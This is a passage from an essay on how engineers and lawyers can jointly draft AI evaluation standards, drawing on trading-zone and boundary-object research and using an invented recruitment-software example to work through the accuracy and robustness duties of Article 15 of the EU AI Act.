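Ambassadors and referred experts both depend on interactional expertise. Collins coined the term after years of fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists. In 2000 he argued heatedly with LIGO's director about whether the team understood the noise in its instruments well enough to build the full-size detectors, although he could not have built one himself. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea to the principle that a community needs both language and practice to sustain its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding through the language alone. Reading textbooks is not enough, because much of what specialists know comes out only in how they talk, so learning it takes months or years of conversation with them.

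Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, which resembles Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who practises the specialism questions two hidden people, a fellow practitioner and someone who has only learned to talk like one. The talker passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. Collins and Evans conjectured that the most fluent talkers would be indistinguishable from practitioners in any test that uses language alone. They did not really believe this, and they ran the game with blind people to find where the conjecture failed. To their surprise, they found no such point. They now think the conjecture needs modifying for some people born with conditions that affect early brain development.

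Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object to using the game as the criterion for interactional expertise. They argue that the game rewards people for sounding like insiders and risks excluding those who are useful because they see things differently. They prefer a 2002 definition, by which an interactional expert knows enough "to interact interestingly" with practitioners. Collins and Evans have the opposite worry, that a "lite" version of the idea would let people claim a say in technical debates before anyone had established what they knew.

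Both worries apply to a drafting group. A lawyer who can pass for an engineer may have stopped asking a lawyer's questions, while one who has only picked up the vocabulary may mislead colleagues about what engineers will accept. The group could use a narrower test than the imitation game. The ambassador writes down how the engineers will respond to a clause before they see it, and the group compares this prediction with their response. An ambassador whose predictions are usually right is doing the job, whether or not they sound like an engineer.

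Galison agrees that an outsider can learn to hold such conversations, but he classes them as out-talk, the kind physicists use over lunch, without the calculations and the hardware. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had to talk in a similar way with the engineers working on a detector for the Large Hadron Collider. They left out their hypothetical particles and discussed gases, circuit failures and resistance to radiation. Somebody who speaks only this language cannot check a calculation. Collins and Evans would agree, since they hold that nobody learns a practice from conversation. A lawyer fluent in talk about evaluations can explain what a court will want to know about a margin of error, but an engineer still has to calculate it.

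### When engineers draft and lawyers check at the end

Suppose a joint drafting group has to write a clause requiring providers of recruitment software to measure how often it rejects suitable applicants. The engineers could write the clause and the test procedure, and the lawyers could then read both.

Having the lawyers review a finished draft takes little of their time. They can change "should" to "must" and ask for a missing definition. But the decision with the most legal weight is who judged which applicants in the test were suitable, and it will probably be in an annex that looks like technical detail. If a lawyer does notice it, changing it means repeating much of the work, so everyone has a reason to let it through. The result is close to an enforced zone, even without any bullying, because the lawyers see only the finished draft and did not follow the reasoning behind it.

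This arrangement suits matters that raise no open legal question, such as the format for recording test conditions. Europe's procedure for harmonised standards also ends with a legal check, but Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and can raise some objections earlier.

### When lawyers draft and commission a metric

Alternatively, the drafters could write the clause and order the measurement from an engineer, much as the physicists ordered their seismometer. The fee may be small, but writing the specification is harder because it requires some of the knowledge the drafters meant to buy. Suppose they ask how often the software rejects men and women. Only when the figures arrive do they realise that the clause is about suitable applicants, so somebody first has to decide who was suitable. The engineer may have foreseen this but was not hired to give an opinion. As with the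 software firm, each correction becomes a new order.

Commissioning works when the drafters can describe exactly what they need, such as the error rate on a named set of records, with a margin of error calculated by a named method. But if they cannot question the figure they receive, they may copy it into the clause without anyone objecting, and a text written entirely by lawyers then depends on one engineer's unexamined choices.

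### When both groups write every clause

Writing everything together takes the most meeting time. It suits subjects for which neither group has a ready method, such as microwaves at the Rad Lab, and is the arrangement most likely to produce a common language.

Two management researchers, Lenfle and Söderlund (2019), in *Large-Scale Innovative Projects as Temporary Trading Zones*, used Galison's account of the Rad Lab to work out how such a language develops. In their theory, it has three elements that grow together:

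- words and formulas, such as Schwinger's equivalent circuits;
- management tools, such as schedules and the division of tasks;
- physical objects, such as prototypes.

They also describe five phases. Someone sets up a project and brings the experts together, the experts clash, a common language emerges, the team uses it, and other people adopt it. At the Rad Lab, the last phase included a handbook on microwave pipes, published in 1951. For contrast, they cite the Time Projection Chamber, a particle detector project that ran from 1974 to 1985 with its experts scattered over several places. No common language developed, and major coordination problems remained. The project manager wrote in a memo that next time the team should "build a circus tent to house everyone".

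Some of this carries over to standards work. If experts normally clash before they find a common language, a chair need not take quarrels between engineers and lawyers in the early months as a sign that the group has failed. The group can also make something like a prototype by having the engineers run a draft test on a real system and give the lawyers the report to argue about.

The setting is harder to reproduce. Members of a standards committee usually keep their ordinary jobs and meet only occasionally, so the committee is more like the Time Projection Chamber than the Rad Lab. Lenfle and Söderlund leave open whether dispersed groups can do as well. The order of the phases is also awkward for a committee. The Rad Lab's main product was radar, so the handbook could be written after the war, but a committee's product is the text itself. Companies and courts that never attended a meeting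 have to understand that text, and shorthand that worked well for the drafters may make it unreadable to them.

The evidence for the theory is also thin. Lenfle and Söderlund call their model exploratory, and they built it largely from Galison's cases, so it isn't independent evidence for his theory.

Joint writing also requires people to be experts and beginners in the same meeting. *Expert and non-expert at the same time* (2023) reports that group dynamics got in the way of this in student teams, partly because of the students' assumptions about teamwork. Senior engineers and lawyers, who have reputations to protect, may find it even harder to ask a naive question.

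In a lighter version, the groups work separately but can always see each other's unfinished work. In *Life in the Trading Zone* (2006), Kellogg, Orlikowski and Yates studied an interactive marketing firm where staff who had to coordinate quickly made their work visible and legible to other groups and kept revising it. A drafting group could do the same with a shared draft that records the reason for each change. At the marketing firm, though, these practices did not end disputes over whose job it was to decide what.

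### When a few people carry meaning between the groups

A standards body can also leave the two groups largely as they are and rely on a few people who understand both. In the scheme, this is a fractionated zone. The drawback is that the body has to find or train these people.

Two French public research institutes, INSERM for health and INRA for agriculture, have long experience with something similar. When a public authority asks, they convene panels of scientists from different disciplines to review the research on a policy question. Each scientist reviews the publications in one discipline. The institute's managers run the panel, and since they do not practise those disciplines, they have to work as interactional experts. Seven managers and three panel leads from five panels, on subjects from stress at work to animal pain, described their methods in interviews, and 46 of the 119 panel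 members answered a questionnaire.

The scientists reported that they disagreed about how much evidence it takes to conclude that there is an effect, a difficulty any engineer or drafter would recognize. They also reported that some members avoided taking a position on controversial subjects because they feared the political reaction.

To prevent trouble, the managers look for members who are competent and can accept a compromise, and who represent rival schools of thought. The animal pain panel at first consisted mostly of livestock specialists, and research from the cognitive sciences came in too late for a full debate. Once a panel is at work, the managers try to bring out disagreements early. Each scientist presents a review to everyone, and the managers ask why particular publications are missing. They also write the joint summary themselves, partly because senior scientists criticise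 a manager's draft more freely than a colleague's.

To settle a debate, they send a chapter to one reader from a neighbouring field and one from a distant field. They have sometimes warned a scientist who threatened to resign after eighteen months how that would look. If the debate remains unsettled, the report prints both views.

A drafting group could copy much of this, especially the two readers and the neutral writer. Printing both views is harder to copy, because a provider needs to know which requirement to follow. The managers' rule of rejecting any position that has no published study behind it could do harm. Scientists can accept that rule, at least in principle. In a drafting group it would silence the lawyers, because an objection that a clause puts the burden of proof on the wrong party does not come from a study.

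The managers' methods are also hard to evaluate, because the managers were describing their own practice and nobody compared their panels with panels run another way.

The managers learned mostly by running panels and thinking about what had gone wrong, although Collins and Evans stress long immersion in a single specialism. That is encouraging for standards bodies, which can hardly send every lawyer to a machine-learning laboratory for years. But almost all the managers had degrees in the sciences their institutes covered, so a lawyer would have more to learn. Go-betweens also need standing, which the managers lacked on an early project, where the scientists saw no use for them beyond booking rooms.

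This arrangement can fail because it depends on so few people. Collins and Evans suggest that when someone learns a field's language without doing its work, their command of it decays or becomes distorted unless they keep talking to practitioners. Machine learning changes so fast that an ambassador who last worked with engineers three years ago may represent views that engineers no longer hold. The two groups cannot easily tell when their only ambassador is wrong, which is a good reason to have at least one from each side.

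### Changing the arrangement as the work goes on

One kind of trading zone can exist inside another, and a collaboration can move from one kind to another, so a drafting group can choose an arrangement for each part of the text. In the recruitment clause, the definition of a "suitable applicant" affects both what the law protects and what the test measures, so engineers and lawyers should write it together, with help from anyone who understands both fields. The engineers can then write the sampling procedure on their own and have the lawyers check it. Once the group has settled the definition, it knows what measurement to ask for and can commission it. If it commissions the measurement first, it is likely to repeat the Cardiff group's mistake with its software firm.

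## Choosing a document or measure both groups can use

However a drafting group divides its work, its engineers and lawyers need at least one thing both can use, such as a test score or a form. Galison gives such boundary objects only a marginal place in his theory because he sees the groups that share them as lacking common rules. But the people in the study that introduced the term did have rules and could not have managed without them, so the study is more useful to a drafting group than Galison's account suggests.

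### The museum at Berkeley

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) is a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, an amateur collector, founded and funded the museum. Its first director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how changes in the environment drive evolution, so he needed many people to record in detail, over decades, which animals lived together and where.

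Those people had other aims. Alexander wanted a record of California's wildlife before farms and towns replaced it. Amateur naturalists enjoyed the expeditions and wanted scientific backing for conservation, while university administrators cared about money and prestige. Trappers cared mainly about the price of a skin. Alexander complained to Grinnell that it was almost impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

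Grinnell wrote collecting rules that anyone could follow rather than trying to interest trappers in evolution. Collectors numbered everything from one expedition in a single series, recorded the place of capture with its altitude and county, and entered the habitat and time in a notebook with a standard format. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label "a specimen is just dead meat". In a handout, Grinnell's students were told to write full notes even on things that seemed to have little value, since nobody could know what later researchers would need.

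Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success to these standardised methods and to boundary objects, such as specimens, field notes and maps. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. Groups define it loosely when they share it and precisely when they use it in their own work. Many collectors finished their job when they had a well-preserved animal, which Grinnell then used to begin a long scientific argument. The methods made this possible because they specified how to collect but not why, so people could follow them whatever they believed about evolution.

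Star and Griesemer describe four types of boundary object, each suited to a different difficulty. The last column gives a possible example of each in an AI evaluation standard.

| Type | Difficulty it helps with | Museum example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository: an indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | Groups study different units, such as one animal or a whole region | The specimen collection | An archive of test results |
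| Ideal type: a simplified description, too vague to fit any one case exactly | Groups work at different levels of abstraction | The concept of a species | The "suitable applicant" |
| Coincident boundaries: one outline that each group fills in differently | Groups have different goals | California, which amateurs mapped with trails and campsites and biologists with ecological zones | "The system", which engineers divide into components and lawyers into responsibilities |
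| Standardised form: the same questions for everyone | People work far apart | The collector's form | A model documentation form |

Most later writers took up boundary objects but neglected the methods. Trompette and Vinck, in *Regreso sobre la noción de objeto frontera*, point out that researchers often cite an object's flexibility but forget the conventions and standards built into it. A drafting group that forgets them will produce a form that everybody recognises but fills in differently.

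Star and Griesemer's warning that a protocol is sure to fail if it only imposes one group's vision on the rest seems too strong, since they list coercion and silencing among the ways people deal with differences between groups. Grinnell's rules served his own research first, and he succeeded partly because he asked for little enough that collecting remained a pleasure. The surviving records come mostly from the director and the patron, a bias that Star and Griesemer acknowledge, and the trappers might have described the arrangement less warmly.

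### Moving between the loose version and the precise one

Two decades later, Star thought that many people who used her term had understood only part of it. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), the French version of an article called "This is Not a Boundary Object", she gives boundary objects three features:

- different groups can interpret the object differently;
- its form comes from the information the groups need and the way they work;
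- people move back and forth between a loose shared version and precise local ones.

According to Star, readers concentrate on flexible interpretation and often mistake it for the movement back and forth.

A drafting group can easily make the mistake of assuming that "fair" is a useful shared object just because engineers and lawyers each have their own meaning for it. Suppose the group agrees that recruitment software should reject suitable men and suitable women at similar rates. The engineers turn this sentence into a test and find that the software rejects 10 of 200 suitable men, or 5 per cent, and 4 of 40 suitable women, or 10 per cent. Two different decisions would have made the rates equal, so the engineers report that they need more women in the sample. Meanwhile, the lawyers work out what a rejected woman would have to prove and find that "similar" is too vague for a court to apply.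 The group then revises the shared sentence to include a minimum sample and a permitted difference. If neither group's detailed work ever changes the shared sentence, the two groups are probably working on separate things under one name.

In a passage that Moore quotes, Star writes that people, often administrators or regulators, interfere with this movement by trying to make the loose and precise versions equivalent. Harmonised standards are designed to do this, because the presumption of conformity lets a precise test stand in for the loose duty. Companies value the certainty, but the test and the duty will sometimes not match, and the committee may have disbanded by then. The university guide *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)* describes Star's cycle, in which boundary objects become standards, the standards leave some practices out, and people create new boundary objects to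 deal with those practices.

A boundary object that works now may stop working. The historian Geoffrey Bowker, Star's partner and co-author, writes in the preface to her *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017) that for her the real question was when something is a boundary object. A drafting group therefore has to check whether engineers and lawyers are both using the object, and check again after the work changes, rather than choose one from a list.

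### Cases that have no box

The practices that a standard leaves out fall into what Star calls residual categories, such as "other", "none of the above" and "not elsewhere classified". Her example in *Residual Categories* (2010) is the official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand. Its compilers put an occupation in one of 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups if too few people do it to matter statistically. Star observes that this rule puts "Prime Minister" in one of those groups. A disease register with a similar rule would put a few cases of bubonic plague under "other".

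Her main example is the early years of AIDS, when doctors associated the disease with gay men. Patients outside that group, such as people who had received blood transfusions, remained puzzling exceptions for several years.

A form can also hide a case by misclassifying it. Star met a homeless man in San Diego whose doctors had prescribed him drugs for HIV. He sold them to people without medical care so he could buy food, but he was still counted in the statistics as a patient receiving treatment.

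Recruitment software has leftovers too. Some applicants send files that the software can't read, and others give up halfway through the online form. An engineer has good reason to remove these records before calculating an error rate, because the software never made a decision about them. But a lawyer may meet these people as complainants, and the published rate won't cover them. The group can require testers to report how many records they removed and why. Someone should also read a sample of the removed records, since a count alone would not have revealed what the man in San Diego was doing with his pills. Star sees no simple solution, because statistics miss rare cases, while a single case may look like one person's misfortune when millions share it.

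### Different words, different meanings, different interests

Even a form with a box for everyone may not help if the groups disagree about something else. Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, distinguishes three kinds of boundary between specialists, each harder to cross than the one before:

- **Syntactic.** People use different words or codes. Once they have a common vocabulary, they can transfer what they know.
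- **Semantic.** People use the same words with different meanings, so they have to translate.
- **Pragmatic.** People understand each other but have conflicting interests, because what one group knows or does can harm another. They have to change what they know and do, which Carlile calls transformation.

Carlile illustrates the scheme with a new engineering tool at a car company, but it also applies easily to a clause on wrongful rejections. Engineers may call these "false negatives", and a one-line glossary entry can explain the term. A harder problem is that "wrongful" implies a breach of duty to a lawyer, while to an engineer it means only that the software's decision differs from the label in the test data. A few worked examples can bring out this difference. Even when everyone understands the terms, the software company's engineer still wants a threshold that the current product passes,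 while a trade union's lawyer wants one that would give rejected applicants a chance of winning a claim.

A glossary will not settle this conflict, and a good one may delay it, because members who use the same terms can easily assume that they agree. The conflict also need not be between engineers and lawyers, since the company's lawyer will probably side with its engineer.

Star and Griesemer mention an example from Mongolia, where local people dissolved fossils in liquid and drank them, and also used them in geomancy, the art of finding favourable places. They guarded the fossil beds against palaeontologists, who valued the fossils just as highly. Both sides knew which objects they were talking about, so a better catalogue would not have resolved the conflict.

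Ariadne's *Limits to Information Transfer*, a magazine article that adapts Carlile's scheme, recommends that groups with conflicting interests find out how they depend on each other and reach informed trade-offs. It includes boundary objects in this process as a way to make each group's knowledge available to the other. For the recruitment clause, a table of consequences might work as such an object. If 1,000 suitable people apply, a wrongful rejection rate of 5 per cent would deny 50 of them a chance of an interview. A rate of 2 per cent would reduce that to 20, but employers might have to interview 200 more unsuitable people. The group would still have to choose a rate, but the table would show how each one affects applicants and employers, which a threshold alone leaves out.

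### Documents that people argue with

This assumes that the groups have some agreed ways of working. Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, objects that many don't. Repositories need a standard index and forms need standard questions, which Grinnell and Alexander had the authority to set, but a newly formed team may have nobody with that authority. Lee argues that such a team uses documents to negotiate the boundary between its specialisms, including who decides what, and that researchers wrongly call all of these documents boundary objects.

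Lee spent more than 200 hours with a team at a natural history museum that was designing a travelling exhibition about dogs. The curators, who were scientists, wrote a long text and regarded it as the plan. The educators treated it as raw material because they believed visitors read very little, and one curator was stunned to find the staff removing whole concepts. The educators' own outline soon replaced the curators' text. Then a designer drew diagrams of how the topics fitted together. The educators thought the diagrams were only for deciding what should stand out visually, but the curators began moving topics around in them, so the educators had to rewrite finished text.

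Another team member, who had to plan the building work, could not get the information he needed from any of these documents. He cut up the educators' outline, the floor plan and the designers' sketches, and pasted together a sheet for each exhibit.

When asked whether this was just a story about people behaving badly, Lee replied that they were nice people with a common goal, doing unfamiliar and complicated work. Lee studied one team in one museum, whose members could meet whenever they liked, so a standards committee may behave differently. But a committee's first drafts will probably have a lot in common with the curators' text. A chair can find out early whether members see a draft differently by asking each of them separately what it is for. If one calls it the plan and another calls it source material, they need to settle that before they edit it.

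Lee wants to keep the idea of boundary objects and suggests that documents used for negotiating may sometimes become them. That would be a reasonable goal for four documents and measures already common in AI. The likely failures described below are predicted from studies of museums and workplaces, not observed in AI committees.

### A benchmark score

Engineers use a benchmark score to compare systems and to see whether a new version is better than the last one. Lawyers would use it as a threshold in a clause, or as evidence that a provider met a duty. Both groups are using the same measure only if they mean the same test questions, scoring rule and version of the system.

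The most likely failure is that people will copy the number into the clause without the rules for producing it. Suppose a standard requires 95 per cent on a named benchmark. One laboratory lets the system answer each question once and gets 94 per cent. Another lets it try five times, keeps the most common answer and gets 96. Both have followed the clause, so the provider passes or fails depending on which laboratory it hired. Like Grinnell's collecting rules, the clause needs to specify the procedure, including how many attempts the system gets, whether its developers may train it on the test questions, and what testers do with answers they can't score. Even a much simpler measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, needs rules about what to count.

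A second weakness of scores is that a benchmark may become too easy, or leak into training data, before the standard that names it comes out. A committee can reduce this risk by specifying the properties an acceptable test must have and naming particular benchmarks only in an annex that it can revise quickly.

### A model documentation form

A model documentation form, often called a model card, records what a model is for, what data its developers trained it on, how it performed in tests and where it is known to fail. An engineer reads it to decide whether the model suits a job, while a drafter checks whether it told buyers what they needed to know. Fixed headings and a version number keep both working from the same document.

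The main danger is that a form will leave out some cases. It may ask for error rates by age and sex, but have no box for applicants who spent two years out of work through illness. Residual answers, such as blanks and "not applicable", are also hard to interpret. Star points out that someone may leave a question unanswered because they are afraid, irritated or don't understand it. On a form about an AI model, "not applicable" could mean that the developer tested for a problem and found none, never tested for it, or misread the question. The form can separate these answers and ask for a reason. It can also include an open field for anything odd the testers noticed, in the spirit of Grinnell's advice to write down even what seems unimportant.

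The collectors who used Grinnell's form were often hobbyists who kept notes for their own pleasure, while the engineers who complete a model form may be writing entirely for somebody else. If they get nothing out of it, they will fill it in at the last minute. A group can guard against this by asking for information that the engineers need themselves, such as the test settings that the next team will have to reproduce.

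### A risk register

A risk register lists things that could go wrong, usually with an estimate of how likely and how serious each one is, the person responsible, and the action they will take. Engineers use it to decide what to fix first, and drafters use it to check whether a provider looked for the harms the law is meant to prevent. Each risk needs a permanent number and must stay on the list after someone has dealt with it, so that both groups can refer to the same entry a year later.

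The register is only useful to engineers if they write in it frankly, but an entry such as "may reject older applicants more often, not yet investigated" is also evidence that the company knew about a problem. The company's lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write less, or to describe the risk as "possible variation in performance across user groups". Clearer definitions won't remove this conflict of interest, because both professions already understand the entry.

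A committee could instead decide who may see the register and what an authority may do with it. For example, its rules could treat a recorded risk with a plan and a deadline more leniently than one the company failed to record. But restricting access could hurt an applicant who has suffered from the problem, because she may need the entry to prove her case. Engineers and company lawyers might agree on secrecy even though it harms her, which is a good reason to include someone on the committee who represents people like her.

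### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Its writers start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence. For recruitment software, the main claim might be that an employer can safely use it to choose whom to interview for office jobs. A smaller claim might be that a human recruiter reviews every rejection, with the system's activity log as evidence.

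Engineers can use a safety case to see which tests are missing. Drafters will recognise it as something like a legal argument, in which a conclusion has to follow from proven facts. The two groups are working on the same object as long as each piece of evidence is attached to a claim and all the claims apply to the same version of the system in the same setting. The safety case takes the most work of the four, but it is also the most promising for a contested clause, because it keeps the loose claim, the precise evidence and the reasoning between them in one place.

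A document that links claims to evidence is likely to fail at the step between them, because lawyers will naturally concentrate on the claims and engineers on the evidence, and nobody may check whether the evidence supports the claims. For example, a log might show that a recruiter clicked "confirm" on every rejection, after an average of two seconds. The engineers can vouch for the log, and the lawyers are satisfied that the legal requirement for human review has been met. Both groups need to decide whether two seconds of attention amounts to a review, but each may assume that the other has already done so. They can ask which finding would make them withdraw the main claim. If nobody can name one, the claim is too vague to be useful.

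People may also disagree about how important a safety case is. Nicolini, Mengis and Swan (2012), in *Understanding the Role of Objects in Cross-Disciplinary Collaboration*, followed scientists for 18 months as they developed a bioreactor, a device for growing stem cells. They found that an object can motivate some members of a project and be only background for others, and that this can cause conflict. The writers of a safety case may see it as central to the project, while the engineers who update the software every week see it as paperwork. Their updates will then gradually make its argument untrue.

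A group can use more than one of these. Star and Griesemer found that boundary objects come in systems, and the AI versions fit together quite well. A safety case can cite a benchmark score as evidence, a documentation form can record how testers obtained the score, and a risk register can list the problems that the safety case does not yet cover.

### Signs that a shared object is failing

Members can spot most of these failures without knowing any theory, and usually before the text is final.

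| Failure | What has gone wrong | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Too loose | Everyone can agree to it because it rules nothing out | Nobody can name a finding that would change the conclusion |
| Too rigid | One group cannot adapt it to its own work | Members cut up the official document or keep private versions of it |
| No local use | One group produces it only because another group wants it | Its writers complete it just before the deadline and never open it again |
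| No handling rules | The groups share the object but not the way to produce or read it | Two competent people follow the text and get different results |
| Missing cases | Some people or events have no place in it | "Other" and "not applicable" are among the commonest answers, or complaints come from people whom the test left out |
| Hidden conflict of interest | The groups understand each other, but one would lose if everyone used the object honestly | Members agree on every definition and keep postponing the same clause, or entries become vaguer once lawyers start reading them |

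## Turning a legal duty into a test: accuracy and robustness

A test report or safety case binds nobody until a clause requires someone to produce it and attaches consequences to the result. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, is a good example because whoever turns it into a test has to make nearly all the decisions that legislators left open.

The European Union's amendments of July 2026 kept the wording of Article 15 but changed its reach in two ways. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where those laws protect people well enough to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15. Some systems that meet the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Recruitment software falls under a separate list of sensitive uses, so its accuracy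 and robustness duties are unchanged.

### What "accuracy" leaves open

Engineers use "accuracy" narrowly to mean the share of cases a system gets right, and loosely to mean how well it does its job, which they can measure in many ways. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not define the word, which leaves the choice of metric to the provider.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose recruitment software sorts 1,000 applications, 100 of them from suitable applicants. (All the figures for this software are invented.) It puts forward 90 of the suitable applicants, rejects the other 10, and also puts forward 40 unsuitable ones. It is right on 950 applications, so in the narrow sense it is 95% accurate. But software that rejected everybody would be right on 900, and would satisfy a clause requiring "at least 90% accuracy".

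Engineers therefore also use recall and precision. Recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the software puts forward, here 90 of 100. Precision is the share of the applicants it puts forward who are suitable, here 90 of 130, or 69%. Adjusting a system to improve one often worsens the other.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how engineers choose between precision and recall. A filter that picks videos for children needs high precision, because leaving out some good videos is better than letting a harmful one through. A system that spots shoplifters may need high recall, and the shop may tolerate false alarms to catch most thieves. A drafter would ask who is affected by those false alarms. Each one takes a few minutes of the shop's time, but the customer whom a guard stops at the door never agreed to it. Tamponi and colleagues say that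 the choice depends on "operational preferences". A standard that went no further would let the shop decide for its customers how many false alarms are acceptable.

### What "robustness" leaves open

Robustness is roughly the ability to keep performing well when conditions change. A report on neural networks that the European standards bodies adopted from ISO describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. Tamponi and colleagues instead ask which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and against which changes.

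They compare two neural networks that look for disease in medical images to show how much depends on the answers. One research team tested its kidney cancer detector against deliberate manipulation of the images, using six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other trained its tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Neither test would have revealed the weakness that the other team was looking for.

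AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives a smaller example in its robustness guide. The software flags false reports, and its worst mistake is to dismiss a true one. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, makes copies with 5% of the words changed at random, and checks whether the software still classifies them the same way. An engineer would recognise this as a sensible test, but a drafter might point out that a random change to a date or a name can turn a report into a different allegation, so somebody has to decide which changes should not affect the classification.

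The metric affects the result here too, as Nolte and colleagues observe. If badly scanned CVs doubled the number of suitable applicants the recruitment software rejected, from 10 to 20, and nothing else changed, its accuracy would fall only from 95% to 94%.

The Act also separates robustness from resistance to deliberate attacks, which engineers usually count as one kind of robustness. Article 15 covers attacks, including doctored inputs, in its paragraph on cybersecurity, and errors, faults and inconsistencies in its paragraph on robustness. An engineer who tests robustness by attacking the software may therefore be testing for the cybersecurity paragraph instead.

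Even the required level is unclear. Nolte and colleagues contrast the "appropriate" level in the Article's opening paragraph with the later demand that systems be "as resilient as possible". "Appropriate" allows a provider to weigh robustness against cost and accuracy, while "as possible" sounds like a maximum. Making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary cases, so a provider who maximized robustness might fall below the appropriate level of accuracy. The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" over their lifecycle but does not define the word.

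Engineers can offer many tests of robustness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the robustness duty with checks such as stress tests, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and deliberately causing faults in a realistic setting. An assessor can use these checks to confirm that the provider looked for problems, but they don't determine what level of failure is acceptable.

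### Reading a score from a small group

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 invented applications came from people aged 55 or over, and the software was right on 40 of them, or 80%. If the clause requires "at least 90% accuracy", the software has met it overall and failed it for older applicants. Before anyone acts on this, an engineer will ask whether 50 cases are enough to show that the software's accuracy for older applicants is below 90%.

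A different 50 older applicants would have produced a somewhat different score, so statisticians report an interval, the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits right-or-wrong counts like this one. The 95% interval contains every possible true rate *p* that differs from the observed rate by no more than 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of cases.

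If the software's true rate for older applicants were 67%, it would get 33.5 of 50 right on average, and chance would move the result by more than about 6.5 only one time in twenty. The observed 40 is just at that limit, so a true rate of 67% is barely plausible and lower rates are less so. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 89%, so the interval for older applicants runs from about 67% to 89%. The interval for all 1,000 applications is much narrower, from about 93.5% to 96.2%, because there are more cases.

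The older applicants' entire interval is below 90%, so their low score is unlikely to be due to bad luck. The "95%" in "95% interval" describes how reliable the method is over many samples. It is unrelated to the software's 95% accuracy, though a reader of the clause could easily confuse the two.

The interval accounts only for chance in which applications were sampled. It would be just as narrow if the recruiters who labelled the applications were prejudiced, or if all the applications came from one city.

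### Measurement choices and value choices

A choice is a matter of measurement if engineers could show by their own methods that someone got it wrong. It is a matter of value if two competent engineers with the same data could still disagree because they weigh people's interests differently. A checklist on Article 15 from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS makes a similar division. Whether the provider has documented its error rates is a yes-or-no question, but whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use has to be assessed in context.

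Most steps in writing a clause involve both kinds of choice, so it helps to record who made each one. The division of labour below is a proposal for the recruitment clause.

| Step | Measurement choice | Value choice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and population | Do the test applications resemble the real ones? | Which jobs and applicants should the software serve? | The provider, in writing, before the test |
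| Metric | What does each metric count? | Which mistake is worse, and for whom? | Engineers and drafters together |
| Groups to report | How many cases does each group need? | Whose results must be visible separately? | Drafters name the groups, engineers set the sample sizes |
| Threshold | What rates do this software, its rivals and human recruiters achieve? | What rate is good enough? | The full committee, including people who speak for applicants |
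| Uncertainty | How wide is the interval? | Who loses if the result is unclear? | Drafters, once engineers have worked out the effect of each rule |
| Retest | Which updates change the results, and how fast does performance drift? | How long may people rely on an old result? | Engineers list the triggers, drafters set the longest gap |
| Cases outside the test | Which of them can the software recognise? | What does the provider owe the people concerned? | Engineers and drafters together |

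The provider has to define the intended use, since it knows what it is selling, but it could make the test easier by defining that use narrowly. For example, it could restrict the use to applications in one language on a standard form, and then advertise the software to everybody. Drafters can guard against this by comparing the stated use with the sales material.

According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the Act already requires the provider's technical documentation to report accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The documentation must also explain why the chosen metrics are appropriate. The data for the group figures is hard to get. The amended Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to look for bias, but only if other data will not do. They must delete it once they have corrected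 the bias or the retention period ends. An engineer who wants to retest every version on the same people needs to hear about these limits from a drafter before designing the test.

The threshold must be set before the test is run, so that a provider cannot pick one that the software happens to pass. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which covers risk management, sets out a duty to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The same Article requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges it. A standard should specify this, or the decision will fall to whichever engineer wrote the threshold into the draft.

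The rule for uncertainty may have more legal effect than any other part of the clause, although it looks the most technical. With a 90% threshold and 50 older applicants, the software can pass with 41 correct results if it fails only when the whole confidence interval lies below 90%. It needs 45 if the clause compares the plain score with 90%, and all 50 if the whole interval must lie at or above 90%. An engineer would see these as three ways of handling sampling error, while a lawyer would see three answers to who carries the burden of proof. The groups can agree on one of the rules without settling which description is correct, and this is as close as the clause comes to the kind of exchange Galison describes.

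The strictest rule is less harsh than it looks because the provider can collect more cases. With 140 older applicants, the system would pass by getting 133 right, or 95%. The strictest rule therefore gives the provider a reason to find more older applicants, whereas under the most lenient rule a small sample works in the provider's favour.

A retest needs fresh applications, especially if the software keeps learning. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Recruitment software that learns from employers' interview decisions learns partly from its own earlier outputs, and its data may never show that the people it rejected would have done well.

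For cases that the test did not cover, the preamble to the Act suggests that a system could safely interrupt its operation outside certain predetermined boundaries, and AESIA emphasises this passage in its guide. Recruitment software would do the equivalent by passing the application to a human recruiter. Engineers can easily make the software recognise an unreadable file or an untested language, but they can't make it recognise every unusual career, and the drafters should not write the clause as if engineers could.

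### Two clauses that only one group can apply

An engineer working alone might write this:

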